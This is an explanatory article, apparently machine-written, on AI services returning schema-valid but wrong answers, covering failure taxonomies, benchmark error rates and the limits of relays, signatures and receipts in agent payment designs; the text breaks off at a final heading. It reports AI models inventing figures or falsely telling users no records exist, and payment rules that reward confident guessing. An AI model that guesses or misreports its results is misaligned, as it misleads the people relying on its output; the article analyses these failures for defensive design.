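# Well-formed wrong answers from AI services: why a relay cannot catch them, and what can

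## What is a well-formed wrong answer?

A well-formed wrong answer is a reply from a computer service that fits the agreed format but is incorrect. Any software can produce one, but AI services deserve particular attention because a model can write correctly formatted text around a false figure as easily as around a true one, and because another program often reads that text. *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for a shared ledger on which AI services call and pay one another, describes a program that sends a recording to a transcription service, passes the transcript on for translation, and pays each supplier. The paper puts such tasks at 10 to more than 100 chained calls, so an early mistake can pass through many services before a person looks at any of the output.

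The *service* in such a call is a program that answers requests from other programs, here usually by running an AI model. The *caller* is the person or program that sends the request and acts on the answer. They often communicate through a *relay*, software that forwards their messages, logs them and, in many designs, signs them. AGNT2 uses a *sidecar*, a relay that runs beside the service.

### Two examples

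A company receives an invoice for 1,480.00 euros. Its accounting program sends the invoice to a data extraction service, which swaps two digits and returns `{"total": 1840.00, "currency": "EUR"}`. If the program pays that amount, the company overpays by 360 euros. The request includes the invoice, which is all anyone needs to catch the mistake.

Now suppose a program asks a service for the current market price of a commodity and gets a wrong number. The request contains only a question, so the caller has to check the number against an outside source, such as a trading venue or a second data supplier. Even then, the caller may have to work out which venue and which minute the question referred to.

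Researchers call plausible but false output from a model a *hallucination*, and conventionally distinguish two kinds. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the input, and an extrinsic one as output that cannot be verified from the input. The invoice total is an intrinsic hallucination, and the price is an extrinsic one. The distinction greatly affects what information a checker would need.

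Both answers pass the usual automated checks. One such check compares an answer with a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields an answer must have and the type of each. For the invoice service, the schema might require a `total` that is a number and a `currency` that is a three-letter code. Both 1480.00 and 1840.00 are numbers, so both pass.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of fixed length (32 bytes in AGNT2) that a standard procedure computes from a message. Changing one digit of the message changes the fingerprint, so anyone who kept the hash can later check whether the text has changed. A *digital signature* is extra data that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Other people can check the signature but cannot feasibly produce it without the key. A valid signature on the invoice answer ties the figure to a key holder, whether that figure is 1840.00 or 1480.00.

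### Four ways a call can fail

The standard vocabulary for sorting failures comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, who published *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2004. They define a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. They then sort failures by domain (wrong content or wrong timing), by detectability (whether a warning reaches the user), by consistency (whether all users see the same thing) and by consequences. Applied to the invoice, the scheme gives this:

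| Failure | What the caller sees | What gives it away | Class in the 2004 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Nothing | A clock | Halt; specifically "silence" |
| Late answer | The total, after the deadline | A clock | Timing failure |
| Malformed answer | `{"total": "1480` and then nothing | A parser or schema check | Content failure, signalled if a check reports it |
| Well-formed wrong answer | `{"total": 1840.00, "currency": "EUR"}` | Comparison with the invoice | Content failure, unsignalled |

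A caller needs only a clock to detect a missing answer, but it cannot tell a missing answer from a late one until the deadline passes. That wait can be awkward with language models. Ruan and Zhang put the median response time in production at 200 to 800 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile at 5 to 20 seconds for requests of medium length, and longer for models that reason at length or use tools.

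An answer is malformed if it has broken syntax, lacks required fields, contains invented fields or stops halfway. Software can detect these errors, and detecting them requires no knowledge of invoices. Ruan and Zhang therefore treat them as validation failures and reserve "Byzantine" for a "syntactically valid response whose semantic content is wrong".

That last kind is unsignalled because a warning, in the account of Avižienis and colleagues, comes from a mechanism that checks the correctness of the delivered service, and a schema check does this for form only. A false total of the right type therefore raises no warning. People who work with AI services often call the well-formed wrong answer a "silent failure", meaning that no alarm went off. In the 2004 taxonomy, however, a silent failure is one where no service arrives at all, which is close to the opposite case and far easier to notice.

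The taxonomy also separates causes from effects, which helps with chained calls. A *fault* is the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error, an *error* is the part of a system's state that may lead to failure, and a *failure* happens when the error reaches the user. For the invoice service, the fault is presumably some weakness in how the model reads digits, the error is the swapped pair in its working state, and the failure occurs when the service returns 1840.00. The company's payment system as a whole then contains an error, but it doesn't fail until it pays that amount. Whether it gets that far depends partly on redundancy, which may be deliberate (a rule that compares each invoice with its purchase order) or accidental (a clerk who happens to remember the amount).

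Avižienis and colleagues define failure against the function a system should perform, which the written specification may describe badly. So a service can comply with its specification and still fail its user. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that identifying one may take judgment. A dispute over the invoice would be short, because the total is printed on the page. With the price, a supplier could reply that the figure was right for a different exchange, or had been right four seconds earlier, and the caller might have no agreed text to point to. An answer is wrong only relative to some *ground truth*, meaning the facts or the specification that the parties measure it by, and for many requests the parties never agreed on one.

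### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

Engineers had a name for components that give bad data long before language models. It comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. Several divisions of an army surround a city, each under its own general, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. Some may be traitors. The loyal ones need a procedure that leaves them all with the same plan whatever the traitors do. The authors reduce this to one commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, with two conditions:

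- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

The hard case is a traitor who sends "attack" to one general and "retreat" to another. In a computer, the generals are processors, and the traitor may be a damaged sensor whose weak electrical signal one processor reads as 0 and another as 1.

The name "Byzantine" has no technical content. In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport recalled that he presented the problem as a story to attract attention to it, and that the generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read the paper. In *The real Byzantine Generals*, Driscoll, Hall and colleagues set out to dispel a belief among engineers that the problem was a myth. They thought this belief might have come from earlier papers describing the problem in human terms, and they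 documented real cases in electronic circuits that involved no malice.

One word covers both accidental breakdown and sabotage because the procedures in the 1982 paper don't depend on the cause. Traitors "may do anything they wish", and a guarantee that holds against every possible behavior also holds against accidents. The cause matters only in the choice of signature. Against random malfunction, Lamport and colleagues propose a simple one, made by multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by *P*, a large power of two. A broken processor would then produce a valid signature with a probability of about 1 in *P*. This method is not enough against what they call malicious intelligence, and designing the signature becomes a cryptography problem. Canini's university lecture *Byzantine Fault Tolerance* also groups accidents with attacks, listing a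 software bug, a hardware failure and a hack as reasons a component might fail arbitrarily.

The 1982 paper is also the source of a lasting ambiguity, because it lets a faulty component do *anything* but addresses the problem of *conflicting information*. Avižienis and colleagues reserve "Byzantine" for inconsistent failures, where different users perceive different things. The invoice answer is not Byzantine by that definition, since there is one caller and one figure. Ruan and Zhang use the word for any arbitrary behavior, which includes the invoice answer. This wider sense is the useful one for AI services. In this sense, a *Byzantine fault* is a fault in which a component may behave in any way, including sending plausible false data, with or without malice.

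Solutions to the Byzantine generals problem ensure agreement, but they don't ensure that the input is correct. Lamport and colleagues also wanted the loyal generals to avoid a bad plan, but they didn't attempt the precise definition of a bad plan that this would require. They also acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, in which case their methods can guarantee only that all processors use the *same* value. If five programs take the wrong commodity price from one service, a perfect Byzantine protocol leaves all five with the same wrong price.

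They also mention that a common way to save money is to assume that a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". A caller that checks only for time-outs and broken syntax relies on nearly the same assumption about its AI service.

### Faulty agents and adversarial agents

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition made for language models. It studies groups of AI agents that exchange answers to questions with a known correct solution. An agent is Byzantine if, in some round, it deviates from ideal behavior and sends its neighbors unreliable information. Such an agent is either faulty or adversarial, and the other agents cannot tell which. A *faulty* agent follows the protocol but gives incorrect or noisy answers because of internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty. An *adversarial* agent does not follow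 the protocol, and may send false answers on purpose or tell different neighbors different things.

That last clause is the best reason for using a single word. A service that misreads digits and a service whose operator has added code to inflate totals can both return 1840.00, and nobody can tell from the answer alone which of the two produced it. Some cases are mixed. *Data Security in Large Language Models* cites work in which misleading details planted in a medical case description led models to elaborate confidently on false facts. In such a case, the model and its operator may both be honest, and the malice lies in the input.

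But the definition is very broad. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, a group of seven agents had four running a stronger model, two running a weaker one and one acting as the adversary. The two weaker agents were the "faulty Byzantine" ones. On a set of 30 commonsense questions, the weaker model was GPT-4o, which was right 72 to 77% of the time before the agents exchanged anything, and the stronger model was GPT-5, which was right 83 to 85% of the time. The agents labelled Byzantine were therefore usually right. Since the definition requires only one bad round, a strict reading would also make the GPT-5 agents Byzantine, because they were wrong about once in six, and the same would go for nearly every AI service. For ordinary model mistakes, it seems better to label answers than agents, because a service that misreads one invoice may read the next thousand correctly.

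### What the word wrongly suggests

The word "Byzantine" misleads most obviously by suggesting intent, and a caller who hears it may look for an attacker who does not exist. Traitors want the attack to fail, but a model can produce a falsehood without any motive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats hallucinations as a special case of statistical error, dividing plausible strings of text into valid ones and errors. Its central result is that even if the training data contained no errors, the objectives that developers optimize in training would lead a model to generate some.

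The comparison with a traitor is also misleading in a more practical way, because a traitor breaks the rules of the exchange, while an AI service can follow them and still be wrong. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, imagine several AI validators that review a request to give a software account write access to a live system. Each one authenticates, receives the same evidence, replies on time, signs the right message and tells everyone the same thing. They approve the request even though it violates a security boundary, and monitoring for misconduct would not detect the error. He and Yu call a wrong judgment from a participant that fully complies with the protocol an *epistemic fault*.

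They accept that treating such a participant as fully Byzantine may be sound as a cautious worst case, but they object that it discards information. Wrong judgments that agree with each other can get a bad request approved, while scattered ones mostly prevent anything from being approved, and a designer would want to handle the two differently.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) observes that Byzantine models typically treat faulty nodes as members of a failure-prone set and give little account of mistakes that validators share because their training data, prompts or reference documents overlap. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026), on networks of medical AI agents, holds that such shared mistakes violate an independence assumption underlying Byzantine protocols. That is not quite right for the classical theory, which allows faulty participants to collude freely and, as He and Yu note, assumes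 no independence among them. The theory does assume a limit on how many participants are faulty at once. Independence matters when someone has to justify that limit for a real system, and the justification is weak if every participant runs the same model and the same smudged invoice can fool them all.

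## How often do AI services return well-formed wrong answers?

The rate depends on the task, the model and how much of an answer has to be right. An invoice record with twenty fields and one wrong total is 95% correct by field, but the company still pays the wrong amount. Several research teams published tests in 2026 that score form and content separately, which gives a rough idea of the rates. On questions that most people find easy, the best current models are wrong 2 to 4% of the time. On a set of deliberately difficult documents, the best system failed to return an error-free record for 39 out of 100.

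### Valid records with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and asked for an answer in JSON, the text format of the invoice answer above. It drew 5,000 items from Wikipedia passages, 209 from PDF documents and 115 from recorded meetings. The models received the documents and meetings as transcripts, so the test leaves out errors from blurred print or bad audio.

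GPT-5.4's answers fit the schema 99.3% of the time. It got 79.8% of individual values right, and 46.9% of its answers, excluding the meetings, were right in every value. On the Wikipedia items, 99.97% of its answers fit the schema and 48.6% matched the reference completely, so about half were well formed but differed from the reference in at least one value. In one meeting, participants described a target market aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", which also fits the schema.

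Accuracy was lower on longer and messier sources. The best model on each type of source got 83.0% of values right for Wikipedia passages, 67.2% for documents and 23.7% for meetings, whose transcripts were about eight times as long as the passages.

These figures probably overstate the rate of real mistakes, perhaps by a lot. The scoring requires an exact match, so it counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American", and "First of December" as wrong where it has "December 1st". A list in a different order also loses points. One sample schema in the paper requires a free-text field called "reasoning", which two correct answers would rarely word the same way. If the scorer treats such fields like any other, the 46.9% is a poor measure of factual errors. GPT-5.4 scores 86.9% instead of 79.8% on a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for shared words.

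The researchers also switched off reasoning (the working a model writes out before it answers) wherever the provider allowed it. They argue that extraction is more like looking things up than solving problems, and that companies typically run such models this way. But many of the questions required combining two passages, so reasoning might well have helped. A model from the researchers' company, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth overall in the table.

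Two tests from LlamaIndex, a company that sells document extraction, are closer to the invoice service. One of them, *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), used 370 business documents of 67 types. Its scorer ignores the order of records and accepts different date formats. The best system scored 95.6% on values, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 93.6%. Long documents were again a problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than fifty. General-purpose models often stopped before the end of a long list. A schema for a list of records usually doesn't specify how many there should be, so a list missing half its rows can pass.

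The second test uses newer models and harder material. For *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 100 documents with 144,141 values to extract. Claude Opus 5.5 got 93.1% of values right but only 61 documents entirely right. GPT-6 Astra got 96.3% of values and 59 documents right. The two measures differ partly because errors cluster. For example, one document is a report of investment holdings with several amendments, and a note in it says that a certain kind of amendment replaces all the earlier tables. A system that misses that one note gets 308 of 3,986 fields wrong.

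The team made these documents harder until few or none of its pilot systems could extract them perfectly, so systems should do better on ordinary invoices. Failed runs and runs of more than three hours also count as errors, so some of the 39 imperfect documents for Claude Opus 5.5 may not have been well-formed wrong answers. LlamaIndex's own product came first in the earlier test and third on error-free documents in the later one.

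For business tasks other than extraction, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, ran GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, through six Python set-ups that connect a model to a schema. Of 5,400 runs, 3,691 produced an answer that passed the schema. An automatic scorer flagged 1,290 of those, or 35%, because they scored below 0.99 out of 1. The share varied enormously by task:

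| Task | Answers that passed the schema | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company policy | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting fields from invoices and complaints | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Routing support requests | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarizing reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |

A flag means that some part of an answer fell short, possibly only one field out of many. In the better set-ups, extraction answers scored about 0.92 on average, so most of the flagged answers were probably nearly right. No person had reviewed the flags, and the tasks were synthetic. The 1% figure for summaries may also be partly due to the scorer, since checking a number is easier than deciding whether a summary is misleading.

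### How enforcing a format can hide a failure

A developer can get JSON from a model by asking for it in the prompt or by forcing it. Forcing usually means *constrained decoding*, in which the software that runs the model blocks, at each step, every next piece of text that would break the schema. The model's answers are then always well-formed, though they can still be wrong.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, compared the two methods on three small models, of the kind that can run on a phone or laptop. Each model got 1,000 short problems, including arithmetic, letter puzzles and true-or-false logic. The results, per 100 answers, come out like this:

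| | Format requested in the prompt | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed and right | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Well formed and wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Malformed | 38.5 | less than 0.1 |

Enforcing the format gives the caller about as many usable right answers as the prompt alone. But with the prompt alone, 38.5% of answers fail visibly, and the caller can try again or pass the case to a person. When the format is enforced, those failures become well-formed wrong answers, and nothing flags them. Someone who monitors only the share of valid answers would see it rise from 61.5% to 100% and conclude that the service had improved.

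Enforcement also lowered accuracy, from 19.7% to 11.0%, if malformed replies that contained the right result count as correct. Ray attributes the drop to small models' limited capacity to solve a problem and format the answer at the same time, and to rigid schemas that leave no room for intermediate steps.

The effect was clearest in a test where every answer was valid under both methods. Ray had a model with 1.5 billion weights turn 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. With the prompt alone, 91.5% of the entries were correct, compared with 48.0% with the schema enforced. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 had the wrong duration and no other error. In one case, the date, time, attendee and topic were right, but a 30-minute meeting was listed as 180 minutes. The schema required only a whole number of at least 1 for the duration, and a calendar program would have accepted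 the entry.

As a counterexample, the same paper reports that enforcement made SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, more accurate because it was so bad at writing JSON unaided. The share of valid answers rose by 53.2 points, but the share of well-formed wrong answers rose by 37.4 points, so the caller got more than two additional well-formed wrong answers for every additional right one. Ray recommends letting a model work out its answer freely and imposing the format afterwards. In a smaller experiment on four models, that order produced 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start.

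The loss of accuracy probably does not carry over to large models. The largest model Ray tested had 3 billion weights, and it still lost 15.3 points. But when Singh and colleagues turned on schema enforcement for three much stronger models on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Enforcement can in principle hide failures at any model size, but strong models produce so little malformed output on short texts that there are few visible failures to hide.

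### When the AI is on the receiving end

So far, the model has made the mistake. It can also be the caller, and get a well-formed wrong answer from conventional software. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, studied this in commercial APIs, the interfaces through which one program queries another company's data. They sent four requests to a service that searches for people by job level and company size:

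| Job level | Company size | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The service reported success each time. Its own term is `vp`, and it writes a range with a comma. The second reply therefore seems to show that no vice presidents work at companies of that size. In the third, the server silently ignored the range, so the count is the same as with no range. That reply is arguably worse, because a careful caller might suspect a zero but probably wouldn't suspect 160,884 records.

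The researchers turned this comparison into a general test. For each input field, they made one call without the field, one with a valid value and one with an altered value, such as a synonym or a different date format. Then they compared the number of results and the first five records. They scored 219 altered calls to 27 vendors and excluded those the server had interpreted correctly. Among the remaining calls, all 111 that altered a field whose permitted values were defined in the schema returned an error message. Of the 61 that altered a field whose values were described only in a sentence in the documentation, 44 failed silently.

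In 110 of the 111 cases, the error came from Monid, a gateway through which the researchers reached all the vendors, and the vendor never received the request. These errors therefore don't show that vendors with good schemas write more careful software. Monid's validator could reject a bad value when the schema listed the valid ones, but it could not apply a sentence written for human readers.

Li and colleagues then gave ordinary search tasks to twelve language models. One search field accepted eighteen department terms, but its documentation gave only one as an example, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that returned no results and no error. When the researchers let the models continue to a final answer, 94 runs ended with an empty result. The model tried another term in 11 of them (12%), and no retry found anything. In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user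 that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

Moving the permitted terms into the schema as a closed list cut failures on the department field from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. A car search had a subtler problem. Its documentation gave the possible conditions as "used or new", and when asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. This stopped once the schema listed the missing option.

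The repair works only when the permitted values are few enough to list. It would not help with the invoice, where 1840.00 is as permissible as 1480.00. Two more vendors produced no silent empty results, in one case because the models could already produce the standard language codes. The sample consisted of cheap, read-only services available through Monid, with which the researchers are affiliated. To look beyond that gateway, they examined 2,501 public API descriptions and found that 40.1% stated at least one constraint only in prose. However, only 0.3% of individual fields had a vocabulary described only in prose.

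### The strongest models on easy questions

Many of the models in these tests are small or no longer current. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that require no expertise, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. The paper also reports how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

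GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and its chance of at least one right answer in four tries was only 97.9%, because it nearly always got the same questions wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly in six tries, and the other half came from answers that varied between tries. A caller who sends the same question twice can detect only the second kind of error.

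Of 5,823 failed attempts, 95% were wrong answers, and the rest were refusals, answers cut off by a length limit and technical errors. When Anthropic's models failed a question, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. If the answer format had only a single field for a number, a program receiving the answer would not get those doubts or alternatives.

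Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one slightly older model had failed, so 2 to 4% is not the error rate on everyday requests. About three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, and the models had no tools such as code or search. People working without aids answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

### From one call to ten

None of these percentages transfers directly to a deployed service. Most of the tests use deliberately difficult cases, so they understate how well a service would do on routine work. Some also remove difficulties that a real service faces. Singh and colleagues, for example, supplied clean transcripts. A service that handles one supplier's invoices in one layout may do far better than any figure above, and the same service may do much worse on a sixty-page contract. In deployed services, as in the tests, a high rate of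 valid answers gives almost no information about the rate of correct ones.

Small error rates also grow quickly in a chain. If each call is right with probability *p*, and mistakes in different calls are independent, then all *n* calls are right with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For chains as long as those in AGNT2, that gives:

| Each call right | All 10 calls right | All 100 calls right |
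|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 2% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real mistakes may well cluster on the same difficult tasks rather than occur independently, which would leave more chains free of errors. With ten calls that are each right 98% of the time, the share of fully correct chains must lie between 80% (if no two mistakes fall in the same chain) and 98% (if they always fall together). The result under independence, 82%, is close to the bottom of that range.

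The exam results suggest that independence is a fair approximation when the questions differ, as the steps of a chain normally do. For GPT-6.2 Astra, raising 97.8% to the fourth power, one factor for each variant, gives 91.5%, close to the measured rate of 92.4% for sixteen correct answers. Repeating a question added almost no risk of error, while each new question added nearly its full risk.

A wrong step does not always spoil the result, because a later service may never use the wrong field or may happen to detect that a total is implausible. The table gives the chance that no step went wrong, which is therefore lower than the chance that the final answer is usable. A single error can also spread, as in the holdings report, where one missed note corrupted hundreds of values.

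For a ten-call task to be free of errors 99% of the time, each call has to be right about 99.9% of the time. An operator can verify that accuracy only by comparing a large random sample of the service's answers with the ground truth. A service with an error rate of 1% would get through 300 checks without an error about one time in twenty. To rule out an error rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the operator would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors.

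## What does a relay check, and what does its signature prove?

Every answer in AGNT2 passes through a relay, called the sidecar, which checks that the answer arrives in time and fits the schema. The sidecar then signs the answer so that others can later confirm which service gave it and which request it answered. The wrong invoice total passes both checks, and the service earns its full fee.

### The route of an invoice

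The accounting program and the extraction service each have their own sidecar. In Ruan and Zhang's design, a first call between the two goes like this:

1. The accounting program's sidecar finds the service in a registry, puts the invoice in a shared data store and submits a signed request to the ledger. The request includes a hash of the invoice, the fee and a deadline.
2. The ledger records the request as pending and places the fee in *escrow*, where neither party can touch it until a stated condition holds.
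3. The service's sidecar fetches the invoice, confirms that the fee is in escrow, writes the request to a local log and passes the invoice to the service.
4. The service returns `{"total": 1840.00, "currency": "EUR"}`. The sidecar parses this text, compares it with the schema and finds no fault.
5. The sidecar computes a hash of the answer, puts the full text in the data store and signs a statement about the call.
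6. The sidecar submits the signed response. The ledger marks the job as complete, releases the fee to the service and updates the service's reputation.
7. The accounting program's sidecar fetches the answer and hands it over.

The fee leaves escrow in step 6, before the accounting program receives the figure in step 7, so even a caller who spots the swapped digits immediately has already paid. The paper's timeline of a call ends with "Fully verified on-chain", which is accurate for the signatures, the hashes and the payment.

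The signed statement in step 5 is an *attestation*, and it covers:

- the identifier of the call
- a hash of the request and a hash of the answer
- a timestamp and the time the service took
- the image digest, which is a fingerprint of the packaged software that the service runs

Companies that often deal with each other can use a faster route. Their sidecars exchange signed messages directly, adjust a running balance with each call, and put a single entry on the ledger for up to 1,000 calls. The answers get no closer inspection on this route.

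### Which failures cost the service money

The four failures from the invoice example have very different consequences under AGNT2's rules:

| Failure | What the relay or ledger does | Fee | Service's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer, because the service crashed | The sidecar notices within about a second and sends no response; the ledger records a timeout at the deadline | Returned to the caller | Counts as a timeout |
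| Late answer | The sidecar cancels the call 200 milliseconds before the deadline and reports a "graceful" timeout | Not spelled out | A penalty, meant to be milder than for a crash |
| Malformed answer | The sidecar repeats the call up to twice, then reports a parse failure | Returned to the caller | Counts as a soft failure; three in a row cost as much as a timeout |
| Well-formed wrong answer | The sidecar signs and submits it "exactly as presented" | Paid in full | Counts as a completed job |

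The last row matters beyond this invoice because reputation brings in business. Callers can search the registry for services above a minimum score, and services with high scores and high completion rates pay lower transaction fees. Returning 1840.00 therefore slightly improves the service's prospects. The caller can open a dispute about quality, but Ruan and Zhang leave the procedure for deciding disputes to later work.

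Suppose the extraction service can't read a smudged total. If it leaves the field out, the answer fails the schema check, and after two more failed attempts the service goes unpaid, but if it guesses, it earns the fee. The incentive to guess is stronger in a chain, because AGNT2 lets a caller bundle several calls so that they all succeed or all fail. A visible failure at the seventh of ten steps would also cancel the fees of the other nine services, even those that had finished, while a wrong guess would cancel no fees. The caller could reduce the problem by allowing "unreadable" as a value in the schema, but a service could then collect its fee by returning "unreadable" every time without trying to read the total.

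Ray's results for small models give an idea of how much money could depend on this. Under AGNT2's rules, an operator who wanted to maximize income would enforce the format, and the caller would pay over 60% more (before any retries) for slightly fewer correct answers.

An operator can also save money by using a cheaper model. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) treats this as moral hazard, in which one party can cut corners because the other cannot observe its effort. In its comparison of two older Anthropic models on a set of agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.36 times as much. If the fee depends only on the answer's format, the operator keeps the whole saving from switching to Sonnet.

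Paying only for correct answers may not make Opus the more profitable choice for the provider. On these figures, and for a fixed number of tasks, the fee per correct answer would have to exceed six times the cost of running Opus on a task. Velasevic and colleagues show that no fee is high enough if the client leaves after the first success, because the provider then collects exactly one payment with either model.

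A caller who discovers bad answers can switch to another service, which discourages services from giving them. Ruan and Zhang rely on reputation to deter systematic fraud by services built on language models, but they rate this protection as low. A reputation score can only reflect failures that somebody records, and an error that nobody notices counts as a success.

AGNT2 is typical in this respect. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 other systems and standards that AI agents use to deal with and pay one another. It checked each for what it calls receipt soundness, which roughly means a firm limit on how often the system accepts work that does not meet the task. None fully provided it; seven did so partially or under additional assumptions, and five not at all.

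Sun and colleagues also ran the escrow contract from ERC-8183, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, in which a designated evaluator approves the work. When the contract checked only that the approval came from the right address, it paid for all 12 submissions that failed the task and only 8 of the 16 that met it. When a program tested the work itself, the contract paid for none of the 12. They constructed these cases, so 12 out of 12 is not an estimate of how often such payments happen. The tasks also had an exact mechanical test, which many AI tasks lack.

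### How much of AGNT2 exists

Most of the rules above are specifications. Ruan and Zhang attached their prototype sidecar to three existing agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph) without changing the frameworks' code. They also built payment channels and an escrow contract and ran them on a local test blockchain. The contract passed all 16 of its tests.

They have not built the ledger that would order the calls, the data structure that would hold the reputations, or the mechanism for proving that the ledger's operator cheated. The component that writes answers to the data store is a stand-in. They have designed the procedure for malformed answers but have not implemented it.

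The missing parts have the least effect on how wrong answers are treated. The existing escrow contract releases the money once it has a valid signature from every participating service. It handles hashes of the answers but does not examine the answers themselves.

### What a valid signature establishes

If the signature on the invoice answer is valid, the holder of the extraction service's key signed a statement linking this request to this answer, and neither has changed since. The service cannot plausibly claim later that it returned 1480.00, or that 1840.00 was the total of some other invoice. (It could still claim that someone stole its key.)

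Guan (2026), in *AEX*, is unusually explicit about where such guarantees stop. AEX is a proposal for adding signatures to the interfaces through which companies sell access to language models, including when other software modifies a request or an answer on the way. Many of these interfaces deliver an answer in pieces as the model writes it, so AEX computes a running fingerprint:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

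Here Hᵢ is the hash of piece *i* together with its position, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The starting value, chain₀, comes from the request. If anyone drops, inserts, reorders or edits a piece, or attaches the stream to a different request, the final value changes.

Guan states that a valid signature does not prove that an output is true. It also does not prove which model weights produced the output, that the provider added no hidden prompt, or that the provider behaved honestly beyond what the signed statement covers.

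Anyone with the invoice and the answer can recompute the two hashes in AGNT2's statement. But the duration and the timestamp come from the service's own sidecar, and Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that a malicious sidecar could forge both. Similarly, the signed receipts in *CATP* (2026), a design for recording which actions an AI agent had permission to take, cannot independently prove that the host computer was honest.

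It therefore matters who holds the signing key. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) surveys seven designs for signed receipts of what AI agents do. In most of them, the agent, its platform or a gateway run by its operator signs the receipt. Figuera objects that this lets the party under scrutiny write its own record, and proposes Sello, in which the called service signs the receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The agent then cannot invent calls or misstate what it sent.

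That is an improvement if the suspect is the agent making the calls. In the invoice example, the suspect is the service, and under Sello the service would sign for its own work. Its receipt would contain a hash of the answer that gave 1840.00 and, presumably, the status "success". Figuera also lists attacks that Sello does not prevent. A service can collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt, or sign an old event a second time, and an agent that calls no services leaves no receipts. No service had adopted Sello when the paper appeared.

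Receipts can expose one kind of false content, a false report about something already on record. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs an agent signs a receipt for each tool call, including facts such as names, prices and the number of results. If the model tells its user that a search returned five results but the receipt records three, the software detects the mismatch. It can do this because it has both the model's answer and the receipt, and it treats the tool's output as ground truth. In the people search that Li and colleagues tested, the receipt would accurately record that the tool returned zero vice presidents, and a model that repeated the zero would pass.

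### Proving that a service did not reply

*Proof of Response* (Polosukhin and Skidanov, 2025), a design from the company NEAR AI, addresses the problem of a service that doesn't respond to a caller. A service may ignore one caller, perhaps because that caller's request takes a lot of resources to process, while staying online for everyone else, so outside monitors would find nothing wrong.

In this network, a request travels through a chain of intermediaries. Each pair of neighbors declares in advance how long it needs to pass a message, and the deadline is the sum of these times. By the deadline, the caller has either a signed reply or proof that a link on the route no longer exists. Otherwise, the caller receives payments for the delay until one of the two arrives.

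In one worked example, the reply is due after 1,000 milliseconds, but an intermediary is offline. Its neighbor, whose own deadline is 700 milliseconds, can then cut the link immediately and send back the proof, or keep waiting and pay for the delay. Both ends normally pay a penalty when a link is cut, because outsiders usually can't tell which end was at fault. If the caller keeps asking and the service never replies, the links around the service disappear one by one until it is isolated. The caller can then prove the isolation to whatever contract governs the service, which can impose a larger penalty. The paper works through several such scenarios but reports no experiments.

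In Polosukhin and Skidanov's design, a signed 1840.00 that arrives on time also counts as a full success, because the design places no requirements on the contents of a reply. It leaves their validity to whatever protocol someone builds on top. Their example is file storage, where the client and the host agree on a fingerprint of the file beforehand, so anyone can compare the returned data with it. An invoice total can't be checked this way, because the caller would have to know it before asking for it. Penalties for silence may make matters worse for the caller, since they give a service that cannot work out the answer another reason to send something.

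### Why 27,000 rejected records say nothing about truth

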